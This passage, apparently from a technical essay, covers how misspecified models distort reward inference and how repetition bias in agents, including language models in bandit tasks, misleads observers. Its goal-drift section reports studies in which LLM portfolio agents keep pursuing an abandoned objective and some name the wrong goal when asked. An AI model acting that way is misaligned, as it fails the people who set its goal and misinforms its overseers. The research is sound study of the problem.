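Settling this question requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between their values, which an earlier study by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) used, doesn't work. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values enormously but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, while two reward functions that are both close to zero can rank all policies in opposite orders.

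Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance instead. It is calculated in three steps:

- Remove from each reward whatever has no effect on the ranking. This includes potential shaping, and also any shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.
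- Rescale both rewards to length one.
- Take half the ordinary distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, as almost all pairs of rewards are. Up to constant factors, it also sets upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one, measured as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst achievable true reward.

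Small errors can make the inferred reward badly wrong by this measure. Skalse and Abate prove that if the policy varies continuously with the reward, as it does in softmax and maximum-entropy models, then no change in the observed policy is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. This is because nearly indifferent agents with opposite preferences behave almost identically. At λ = 0.025, an agent that gives A 51% of its orders finds A better by 1.60 dollars a week, and one that gives A 49% finds B better by the same amount, so a sampling error of two percentage points would reverse the ranking. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of shaping.

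How much this matters depends on whether the observer knows λ. STARC ignores the size of rewards, so it counts a reversed preference worth 1.60 dollars as heavily as one worth a million. If the observer knows λ, the reversal in this example costs the agent 1.60 dollars a week. Otherwise, the same near-even split could come from a very erratic agent with a strong preference between suppliers, for which the reversal would be expensive.

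### A slightly wrong discount factor

More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate show that if the agent's discount factor differs even slightly from the one the observer assumes, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5. This theorem applies to every model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including all three in the table above, and to every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

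The warehouse, with its two states of stocked and empty, is enough to show why. As before, B adds 10 percentage points of risk, and the agent gives A 88% of its orders, which puts A ahead by 80 dollars. The agent's real discount factor is 0.9. The observer assumes 0.95, and doesn't know the cost of an empty warehouse, κ, or the immediate advantage of ordering from B, which we can call m. Any pair of values fits the orders perfectly as long as

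0.95 × 0.1 × κ − m = 80

Suppose that the observer picks one of these pairs and gives it to an assistant that takes over the ordering and uses the correct discount factor. A's lead is then

0.9 × 0.1 × κ − m = 80 − 0.005κ

The table shows four rewards that fit the record equally well.

| Inferred κ (dollars) | Inferred m (dollars a week) | Orders from A at 0.95 | Orders from A at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
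| 0 | −80 | 88% | 88% |
| 1,895 | 100 | 88% | 85% |
| 16,000 | 1,440 | 88% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 3,720 | 88% | 5% |

In the last row, the assistant buys almost everything from B. The agent's true reward ranks policies higher the more often they order from A, with earlier orders counting for more. The reward in the last row exactly reverses this ranking of all policies, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

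The mechanism is potential shaping. Moving reward from one period to the next leaves behaviour unchanged only if the later amount is scaled up to make up for discounting. An observer with the wrong discount factor gets the scaling slightly wrong, and the mistake grows with the amount moved. With a better guess at the discount factor, it takes a more extreme reward to reverse the ranking. If the observer had assumed 0.901, the ranking would reverse only for κ above 800,000 dollars. But the theorem sets no limit on how large rewards can be, so its conclusion holds however small the error in the discount factor is.

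Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands it one square right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of those landings, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal landing. On the slippery grid, both give 1 on average for a step to the right, so no one could tell them apart from any record of the agent's behaviour there. On a firm floor, the same step gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

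That example works only if the reward depends on where the agent lands. In the warehouse, the problem remains even though the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the observer has the right discount factor but thinks B adds 12 percentage points of risk instead of 10, A's real lead under the inferred reward is 80 − 0.018κ, which turns negative once κ exceeds about $4,400.

### Agents that change their minds

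All of these results assume that the agent discounts exponentially, giving a reward t periods away the weight γ^t. Much behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person with k = 1 who is considering joining a gym. Joining costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 in the next period, and the benefits are worth 30 in the period after that. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they would rather go home.

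A *naive* agent, which doesn't foresee its change of mind, joins the gym and then goes home. An observer who assumes optimal choice with exponential discounting could explain paying for an unused membership only by concluding that joining is pleasant in itself, or that going home from a gym is better than just going home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change of mind and never joins. A *resolute* agent joins and exercises because it sticks to its original plan.

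Correcting the model solves only part of the problem. Skalse and Abate give the observer the right type of agent (in a softmax version), the right discount function and unlimited data. They prove that in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, for each possible true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight that the agent gives to the next period, which for the gym-goer is one half. An assistant meant to serve the gym-goer's long-term interests, for example by planning with a discount factor of 0.99, could not rely on the inferred reward. This result is about identification, and Skalse and Abate leave to future work what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount function, such as exponential instead of hyperbolic.

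Psychologists also explain such reversals by a conflict between two systems, one fast and impulsive (system 1) and one slow and deliberate (system 2). *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) simulates agents of this kind on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choices, but resisting temptation reduces its utility by five times the value that system 1 gives up. System 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 and system 2 one of 0.99, so temptation fades quickly with distance. With these numbers, an agent choosing which snack to receive after a fixed delay would take the donut if the delay were zero or one step, and the smoothie if it were two or more. On the grid, agents that start far enough away detour around the donut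 to reach the smoothie, while agents that start close to the donut eat it.

Peysakhovich then sampled 50 slightly noisy trajectories, starting from all over the grid, and fitted several IRL models to them, repeating the exercise 16 times. The models were given the true discount factors. The model that assumed a rational agent inferred that the agent likes donuts, because it could not otherwise explain why an agent next to a donut eats it. Models with the correct two-system structure attributed this preference to system 1 only. Peysakhovich also distinguished agents whose system 1 expects future choices to follow its own preferences from agents whose system 1 foresees the compromise. Fitting a model of the first kind of agent to the second kind gave the wrong preferences, even though the model was partly correct. Fitting a model of the second kind to the first still recovered the correct order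 of preferences.

Peysakhovich concludes that a designer who relied on the rational model could make the agent worse off, for instance when judging whether it would prefer a donut or nothing. This is an inference from the estimated rewards, as the study didn't simulate any interventions and gives no figure for the harm. The rewards imply that giving the agent a donut instead of nothing would lower system 2's reward by one unit, half the difference between its rewards for the donut and the smoothie, and raise system 1's reward by one unit. This counts as harm only because Peysakhovich treats system 2's reward as the agent's true one. The trajectories can't confirm that, just as Bob's behaviour can't show whether he values smoking.

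### How much the worst cases matter

The sensitivity theorems describe worst cases. A model counts as not robust if even one pair of rewards produces similar behaviour but lies far apart, even if the model works well for most rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards may remove the damaging pairs. In an extreme case, where the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it no longer affects which policy is best. The observer may also know that the true reward very probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple rewards. If the model is robust within that set, and the method always picks a reward from it when one fits, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with the same high probability.

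In the warehouse example, an observer who knows both prices, and knows that the agent cares only about money and stock, can set m to 100. That leaves only the second row of the table, where the inferred κ is 1,895 dollars instead of 2,000. An error of about 5% in the discount factor therefore causes an error of about 5% in the reward. The observer can achieve the same without assuming anything about m by watching the agent after A moves its depot, because the new orders are enough to infer m whatever the discount factor is.

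Some experimental evidence supports this more hopeful view. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested IRL with many models of irrational choice from behavioural psychology. Misspecified models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

Restricting the set of possible rewards helps only if the restriction is true. An observer who wrongly rules out a liking for A will still miss any favouritism. Restrictions also do little to prevent the other failures. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that they hardly change which departures from softmax or maximum-entropy choice are safe, and the result about small changes in the policy still holds for any set that contains all rewards of some given size.

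Data from several environments correct an error only if the error's effects differ between them. In the warehouse, the effects of a wrong discount factor differ, but those of the old price list don't. The agent will believe B charges 1,100 dollars both before and after A moves its depot, so a single reward with the same false preference for A will fit both periods perfectly, with κ at its true value. To discover the mistake, someone would have to send the agent the new price list and see whether it switched to B.

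## What is inertia, and do AI agents show it?

A purchasing agent that orders from supplier A for fifty weeks may find A better every week. A test for inertia would compare two copies of the agent that face the same prices, stock and delivery times, where one ordered from A last week and the other from B. The agent shows inertia if the copies tend to choose differently even though last week's order doesn't affect what either supplier's goods are worth.

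Long runs of the same choice are weak evidence of inertia. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated agents that chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. In one condition, the agents followed only the payoffs they had learned and had no built-in tendency to repeat choices. Xie trained a language model to predict their choices, once with the payoffs and once from past choices alone. Its average prediction error (log loss) was 0.392 with payoffs and 0.475 without, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. Past choices predicted later ones well because they reflected what the agents had learned to value.

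### Where inertia comes from

The simplest source is a *repetition bias*, the bonus b that the choice rule may give to the supplier used last. If a⁻ is the previous action, softmax choice becomes

π(a|s, a⁻) ∝ exp(λ[Q(s, a) + b·1(a = a⁻)])

where ∝ means "in proportion to", and 1(a = a⁻) equals 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier case, A charges 1,000 dollars a week, B charges 900, and the agent orders from B in 92% of weeks. With a bias of 150 dollars toward the supplier it used last, the agent orders from A 78% of the time after a week with A, but only 0.2% of the time after a week with B. If it was using A when B cut its price, it takes about four and a half weeks on average to try B, and then it almost never goes back, because a single order from B shifts the bias to B.

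A bias that depends on more past choices fades more slowly. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) models such a bias by giving each option a *choice trace* between 0 and 1. Choosing an option moves its trace a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, while the other option's trace shrinks by the same fraction. Each option's bonus is proportional to its trace. If the fraction is 0.1, ordering from A for twenty weeks raises A's trace from 0 to 0.88. The agent would then have to order from B for six weeks in a row before B's trace overtook A's.

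Psychologists call this kind of repetition perseveration. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* distinguishes it from habit, which depends more on the situation and on past rewards. The article also cites two classic principles of learning. Under the "law of effect", animals repeat actions that brought them a reward, and under the "law of exercise", they repeat what they have done before, rewarded or not. A repetition bias follows the law of exercise. If the bias is negative, the agent tends to alternate between actions instead.

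A *switching cost* c, by contrast, is a real loss to the agent when it changes its action. Suppose the agent must spend 1,500 dollars testing B's parts before it can use them. With γ = 0.9, saving 100 dollars every week from now on is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 dollars today, so the agent does better by staying with A. It should switch if the price gap rises above 150 dollars, if the cost of testing falls below 1,000 dollars, or if it gives enough extra weight to future savings. If a strike at A forces it to test B's parts, it has no reason to return to A when the strike ends.

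Slow learning causes inertia by keeping the agent's beliefs out of date. Many learning agents estimate each option's value and, after each experience, move the estimate a fraction α, the *learning rate*, of the way towards the latest outcome. Suppose B used to charge 1,100 dollars, the agent learns prices only from its own invoices, and α is 0.1. The agent needs seven orders from B at 900 dollars before its estimate of B's price falls below A's. But it starts by giving B only 8% of its orders, so the first of those seven comes after about thirteen weeks on average. More experience corrects the agent's beliefs only if it is with the option the agent avoids.

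An agent may also learn faster from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones, which Hoxha and colleagues call a positivity bias. A supplier that does well early on then keeps its good reputation with the agent through later disappointments. They cite a meta-analysis of nine human datasets that found evidence of both this bias and a separate repetition bias. A learner's history can even lock it into the worse of two strategies, according to a theoretical model in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Random deviations may free it, but not in one of the situations studied, where the better strategy isn't stable.

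An inattentive agent would respond to the new price if it saw it. If it has a 10% chance of checking prices each week, there is a 35% chance that it still hasn't noticed B's price cut after ten weeks. Once it checks, or someone sends it the new price, its estimate changes all at once.

Language models have another source of inertia. A language model agent chooses its next action by continuing a text, called its context, which usually includes its own earlier actions. These models are good at picking up a pattern from a few examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) argues that they mistake their own earlier responses for examples to imitate. It reports that, in identical states, models imitate themselves more when the context is longer.

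This inertia can therefore grow during a task. Deleting the earlier actions or starting a new session removes it, but may also remove useful feedback. The study trained models to prefer their responses from shorter contexts over those from longer ones, and combined this with context management. It reports less inertia and better performance in eight agent environments and one research task.

### When repetition pays

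An agent with a switching cost may be right to stay where it is. Repetition can also be worthwhile when changing costs nothing, because a policy that responds to every detail of the situation takes effort to run. Gershman (2020) traced perseveration to this trade-off between reward and complexity. The complexity of a policy can be measured by how much information the agent's action gives about the state it is in. If the agent maximises expected value minus 1/λ for each unit of complexity, its best policy is

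π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(λQ(s, a))

where P(a) is how often it takes action a across all states. The factor P(a) favours whatever the agent usually does. An agent that gives A 90% of its orders overall would treat A as if it were 88 dollars a week cheaper than it is. It sometimes misses a better price, but it needs to pay less attention to the prices. Weis and Kunde (2023), in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, mention a related possibility for people, who may stick to one way of solving problems to save the cost of deciding between several.

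Hoxha and colleagues simulated the evolution of agents to test when repetition is beneficial. In each generation, 1,000 agents played 160 rounds of a *two-armed bandit*, a game in which the player chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The 50 agents that chose the better option least often died out, and the 50 that chose it most often left two copies each. The researchers ran the 200-generation simulation 100 times in each environment.

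A tendency to repeat evolved in every run when agents had 80 rounds to learn each pair of options. It evolved in 84% of runs when the options paid off 95% and 5% of the time, but never when they paid off 55% and 45% of the time. In all nine environments where the better option became the worse one during the game, agents evolved to alternate instead. Hoxha and colleagues explain that repetition helps an agent ignore chance losses, but only once it has found the better option. The positivity bias was more reliably useful and evolved in every run in six of the seven stable environments. In the standard environment, populations that started with this bias never evolved a tendency to repeat.

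Repetition may also make up for other weaknesses. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* fitted a model to the choices of mice, then simulated mice with stronger and weaker repetition biases. The simulated mice earned the most when their bias was close to that of the real ones. They could earn more by learning more slowly from rewards and giving those rewards more weight, but then repetition no longer helped. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* found much stronger repetition in small neural networks than in people when payoffs drifted over time, and suggests that repetition may protect the networks from losses caused by exploring too much.

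### Language models in simple choice tasks

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave a two-armed bandit task to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The models played space explorers looking for gold. In each of 100 rounds, a model received a list of its previous trips and their results, then chose Planet X or Planet Y by answering with a single letter. They ran 200 games for each model in each condition, and the conditions differed in the payoffs and in how randomly the model sampled its answers.

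In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so the choice between them made no difference. People in an earlier study split their choices about evenly. The language models nearly always started with planet X and then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet in at least four-fifths of rounds in 90–97% of games. After a round with no reward, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better planet in 95–98% of rounds at this setting, so they lost few rewards by sticking to one planet.

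To explain this behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted a softmax model with a learning rate and a precision capped at 5. Average learning rates were low, at 0.09–0.22 with equal payoffs and 0.17–0.33 with unequal ones. Precision was almost exactly at the cap in every condition but one. The fitted model had no repetition term, so any tendency to repeat choices had to show up as slow learning or high precision.

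A rough calculation suggests that these two parameters are not enough. It assumes that a find counts as 1 and nothing as 0, which matches the reported totals. With equal payoffs, a model that always visits X comes to value it at about 0.25, while the unvisited Y stays at its starting value of 0. At a precision of 5, the model should still choose Y in about 22% of rounds, far more often than the language models switched. Reducing this to 3% would require a precision of about 14 or a repetition bonus of a little over 2 on the log-odds scale (λb in the notation used here), and the fit allowed neither.

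Wang and colleagues describe the precision at the limit as genuine determinism, but later say that adding a repetition term could show whether it comes from misspecification instead. Their estimates therefore don't establish whether the language models learned slowly and chose precisely, or copied the choices listed in the prompt.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) included a separate repetition term. The study used a game with four buttons, where one turns up red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then guesses which one is biased. In each round the game may block up to three buttons, which helps distinguish a player who follows the evidence from one who keeps pressing the same button. The researchers tested 46 people for 100 games each, and language models for at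 least 1,400 games in each condition.

The table gives their inertia weights (again λb) for the eight models that they tested at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.452 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.046 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.856 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.595 | 0.106 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.552 | 0.316 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.513 | 0.050 |
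| GPT-5 mini | 0.415 | 0.257 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The inertia weight for people was 0.059, which multiplied the odds of pressing the previous button again by 1.06. GPT-5's weight at low reasoning effort multiplied those odds by 4.3. With more reasoning, most of the models came close to the human value. The fitting procedure didn't allow weights below 0.05, so the lowest values in the table may mean no inertia.

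A positive weight doesn't prove that an agent has a repetition bias, though. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted their model to an optimal player, which always presses the available button most likely to be the biased one. This player is designed without a repetition bias, yet its weight was 0.646. This is probably because the fitted model gives beliefs little influence in the early rounds, whereas the optimal player relies on them from the start, and the repetition term accounts for some of the difference. The drop in GPT-5's weight with more reasoning is therefore better evidence of a repetition bias than the size of any single weight.

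The same study distinguishes repeating a choice from failing to update on evidence. In the fit for gpt-oss-20b, second-round evidence had only about a tenth of the weight of first-round evidence at low effort, while all rounds had almost equal weight at high effort. In one game, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. The model's internal activity stayed close to its pattern for C at low effort but moved to its pattern for A at high effort. The study didn't intervene on this activity, so it doesn't show that the activity caused the choices.

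### What happens when the goal changes

Inertia matters more to an observer when the agent's goal has changed. Researchers study such changes as *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. The term covers more than inertia. For example, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that checks other agents' answers and rejects correct ones because it gives too much weight to its own role.

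Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The models' main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but they first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. They had to check the fund's size themselves and return to the main goal once it reached the target. The prompt told them to sell their high-emission stocks at that point.

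Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift over the next ten steps. In drift through action, the agent invested less of its available money in low-emission stocks than in a run without the profit phase. In drift through inaction, it failed to sell the stocks it had bought for profit. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with profit phases of up to 64 steps.

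Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially. GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Drift through inaction was generally greater than drift through action. Without added pressure to pursue profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku put almost all its new money into the right stocks, but the longer the profit phase was, the more of its old stocks it kept.

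Agents may drift because the goal, stated at the start of the prompt, becomes too distant as the text grows. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token (a word or part of one). Drift was much lower than in the original experiment, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction, so distance alone doesn't explain the effect.

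They then tested whether the models were copying patterns in their own record. They kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies in the profit phase with random strings. Longer records of this kind led to more drift, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The test also shows less about goals than about copying, because a model that answers with random strings gets a high drift score for failing to invest in low-emission stocks, even though it isn't pursuing profit.

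In a third test, models continued records that another model had produced. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift through action when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences for individual models were again not significant.

Copying can also make an agent look more committed to its goal than it is. In other runs, the goal stayed the same while investors and colleagues sent messages urging the agent to abandon it. When the goal was strongly worded, the models drifted very little. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can stay on its goal just by repeating its first responses. The same repetition can look like disloyalty after the goal changes.

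### Newer models and an old record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio experiment with newer models, all from 2025: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. This time the agents had to minimise emissions first and then switch to profit. When all the money is invested, the drift score is the share in the wrong stocks.

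When the models continued their own record after a 32-step emissions phase, they consistently recognised that the goal had changed. Most had low drift scores, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully follow the new goal. In a harder version of the task, GPT-4o mini completed the emissions phase and the next ten steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten more steps. Most of the others named the right goal and invested each new budget in profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

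Unclear instructions may account for some of this. In a related test, GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. But models in the goal-switching runs were told this too, and most still kept the old stocks. The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where agents put patients in order, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

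In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to say that it should minimise emissions. They didn't tell the model about the change, and they left the rest of the record as it was. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually adopted the new goal. The trades don't show whether the models that kept maximising profit missed the edit or noticed it and followed the earlier record anyway.

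An observer who saw only these trades would conclude that the models wanted profit, the goal they no longer had. In the goal-switching experiment, the conclusion would depend on whether the observer looked at the agent's recent purchases or its whole portfolio. Suppose an agent receives the same budget at every step, prices don't change, and it invests in low-emission stocks for 32 steps and profitable ones for the next ten without selling anything. Its latest purchases all serve profit, but 76% of its portfolio is still in low-emission stocks. An observer who assumed that the agent chose its whole portfolio from scratch at every step would infer that it still cared mainly about emissions.

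Reading the agents' own statements would have corrected this mistake in the 2026 study, since most of the models named the new goal even while they kept the old stocks. The statements would have been less helpful in the 2025 study. Arike and colleagues asked each model its goal at the end of runs that combined the goal switch with pressure to keep pursuing profit. The models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs.

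## How does ignored inertia distort the objective and the predictions?

An example with two suppliers shows how far an observer goes wrong by ignoring inertia. Suppose supplier A is worth 20 dollars a week more to the purchasing agent than the other supplier, and the agent's choice rule adds a bonus of 80 dollars to whichever supplier it used last. At a precision of 0.025 per dollar, 40 dollars changes the log-odds of a choice by 1. Measuring value in units of 40 dollars therefore makes the precision 1, A's real advantage u = 0.5 and the repetition bias b = 2. The agent's orders don't affect later prices or deliveries, so one week's choice affects the next only through the bias.

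After a week with A, the log-odds of ordering from A are u + b = 2.5, so the agent orders from A 92.41% of the time. After a week with B, the log-odds are u − b = −1.5, so it orders from A 18.24% of the time.

### A preference that looks too strong

In the long run, A's share of the orders, p, has to reproduce itself from one week to the next:

p = 0.9241p + 0.1824(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.706. Without the bias, the share would be 0.622. An observer who assumes softmax choice with the right precision but no inertia takes the log-odds of the long-run share to be A's advantage, and infers

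log(0.7063 / 0.2937) = 0.877

The observer thinks that A is worth 35 dollars a week more to the agent than B, when the true figure is 20.

The same calculation works for any u and b. The agent leaves A with probability 1/(1 + exp(b + u)) and leaves B with probability 1/(1 + exp(b − u)). Over a long record it must leave each supplier equally often, so the ratio of weeks with A to weeks with B equals the chance of leaving B divided by the chance of leaving A. The observer's estimate, û, is the logarithm of that ratio:

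û = log[(1 + exp(b + u)) / (1 + exp(b − u))]

When b = 0, û equals u. As b grows, û rises at a rate equal to the chance of repeating A minus the chance of repeating B, which is positive whenever the agent prefers A. When b is very large, the 1s in the formula are negligible and û approaches 2u. So for any positive bias, the estimate lies between u and 2u. It can come close to double the true gap because the preference makes an agent that rarely switches both slower to leave A and quicker to leave B.

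With b = 1.45, about the inertia weight that Guiomar and colleagues estimated for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the observer would infer a gap of 0.81. With the weight they estimated for people, about 0.06, the observer would infer 0.51, and the error would hardly be worth correcting. An agent with a negative b tends to alternate, so it looks less interested in A than it is. At b = −2, the observer would infer a gap of only 0.12.

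The ceiling of 2u holds only if the agent remembers just its last choice. Suppose the bonus instead follows a choice trace that fades very slowly. Each supplier's trace then settles near its long-run share, so A's net bonus is b(2p − 1). The long-run log-odds of A must equal u + b(2p − 1). For u = 0.5 and b = 2, the log-odds are about 2.04, or about four times the true gap.

Ignoring inertia also makes the observer too confident. Each order resembles the one before it, so 100 weeks of orders carry about as much information about the long-run share as 15 independent choices. The usual formula, which assumes independence, gives the observer's estimate a standard error of 0.22, but the true standard error is about 0.57.

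### Which predictions go wrong

The table compares the observer's forecasts with what the agent does on average. In the last four rows the observer knows how the suppliers' terms have changed and applies the same change to the inferred gap. For example, if the suppliers swap terms, the real gap becomes −0.5 and the observer assumes −0.877.

| Situation | Forecast share of A | Real share of A |
|---|---|---|
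| Next order, after a week with A | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| Next order, after a week with B | 0.706 | 0.182 |
| First order with the history wiped | 0.706 | 0.622 |
| First order after the gap reverses | 0.294 | 0.600 |
| Fifth order after the gap reverses | 0.294 | 0.386 |
| Long run after the gap reverses | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Long run after the gap doubles | 0.853 | 0.850 |

The long-run forecasts are almost exactly right. The large errors are in forecasts that depend on the last order or cover the weeks just after a change. If a strike at A forces the agent to place one order with B, the observer gives it a 71% chance of going straight back to A, but on average it stays with B for another four or five weeks. The observer also expects a change of supplier in 41% of weeks, while the agent changes in 11%.

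After a reset, such as the start of a new session, the agent's first order goes to A 62% of the time, not 71%. The first orders after many resets would show the true gap of 0.5, but the observer might think the agent's preference for A had suddenly weakened.

When the suppliers swap terms, the agent that has just used A still orders from it again 81.8% of the time, because the bonus outweighs the new disadvantage. After B, it orders from A only 7.6% of the time. The agent last used A in 70.6% of cases, so A's share in the first week is

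0.7063 × 0.8176 + 0.2937 × 0.0759 = 0.600

Each further week closes about a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.294. The observer expects the whole drop at once.

Collecting fresh data may not help. Over the first three weeks after the swap, agents of this kind still place 53% of their orders with A. An observer who starts again with only those orders infers that A is better by 0.11, when B is better by 0.5. As more orders are added, the estimate of A's advantage falls, reaching the correct value of −0.50 after fourteen weeks. It then continues towards −0.877, which overstates B's advantage.

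These figures are averages over many agents, and the record of a single agent can mislead even more. If an agent has the same bias but no preference (u = 0) and no history before its first order, it chooses the same supplier six times in a row 53% of the time. Without the bias, it would do so 3% of the time.

The forecast for a doubled gap is accurate because the estimate is almost proportional to the real gap over this range. It is too large by a factor of 1.75 at u = 0.5 and 1.74 at u = 1, so doubling the inferred gap gives nearly the same estimate as the doubled real gap would.

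That no longer works if the terms change by a fixed amount. Suppose B adds free storage, which the agent values at 0.7 (28 dollars a week). B is now better by 0.2. The observer subtracts 0.7 from 0.877, concludes that A is still slightly better, and forecasts that A will keep 54% of the orders. A actually gets 64% in the first week, and its share eventually falls to 41%. The observer therefore overestimates the change in the first week, underestimates it in the long run, and wrongly expects the agent to keep using A more than B.

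Economists face the same difficulty when they forecast the effects of taxes and subsidies. People's short-run and long-run responses to a price change can be very different when their choices depend on past purchases (Aguirregabiria, 2022, *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*). A forecast that ignores this dependence gives the same estimate for both responses.

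### Habit and price sensitivity

So far the observer has known how much a price change matters to the agent. Researchers who study consumers usually have to estimate this from the same purchases. If they ignore inertia, whether they overestimate or underestimate price sensitivity depends on how long the price changes last.

In the two-supplier example, suppose a small price cut raises A's advantage by 0.1 for one week. A's share rises by 0.9 percentage points that week. It would rise by 2.1 points if the agent had no inertia but gave A the same overall share. If prices fluctuate independently from week to week, an observer who ignores inertia will therefore underestimate the agent's sensitivity to price by more than half. But if the cut is permanent, A's share eventually rises by 3.6 points, so an observer who ignores inertia and has seen only lasting changes will overestimate the agent's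 sensitivity by a factor of about 1.7.

Brunner, Heiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale*, studied temporary price changes. They tested their method for modelling grocery shopping on simulated shoppers with invented prices. Each shopper had hidden traits that determined how much they liked each product, how strongly its price affected their choices, and how large a bonus went to the product they had last bought in the same category. On every trip, each product's price varied randomly around a fixed level, and the shopper bought something in at least half of the categories. In the runs with five traits, the average bonus works out at 2.5 on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the purchasing agent's.

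Brunner and colleagues fitted two models with the same hidden-trait structure, one with the inertia bonus and one without. They calculated each product's *own-price elasticity*, the percentage change in the chance of buying it when its price rises by 1%. In a test with six categories of ten products each, every simulated shopper disliked higher prices, so the elasticities should have been negative. The model with inertia gave negative average elasticities throughout. The model without inertia gave elasticities near zero, and its 95% intervals included zero for every product, so an observer relying on it couldn't have ruled out that none of the shoppers cared about price.

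Brunner and colleagues' explanation is that a model without a habit term may treat repeated purchases as a sign of lasting taste. A shopper who keeps buying the same coffee when its price goes up then appears to love it. This probably accounts for part of the result, since one-week fluctuations in the two-supplier example cut the estimated sensitivity only by about half, not to near zero.

More data from the same shoppers didn't remove the problem. As the researchers increased the number of categories to 200, with 40 shoppers making 20 trips each, prediction error fell for the model with inertia but stayed roughly the same for the model without it. Brunner and colleagues warn that the comparison favours their own model, because they built inertia into the shoppers' behaviour. The comparison shows what happens when an observer leaves out inertia that is present, but it doesn't measure how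 large the effect is among real shoppers.

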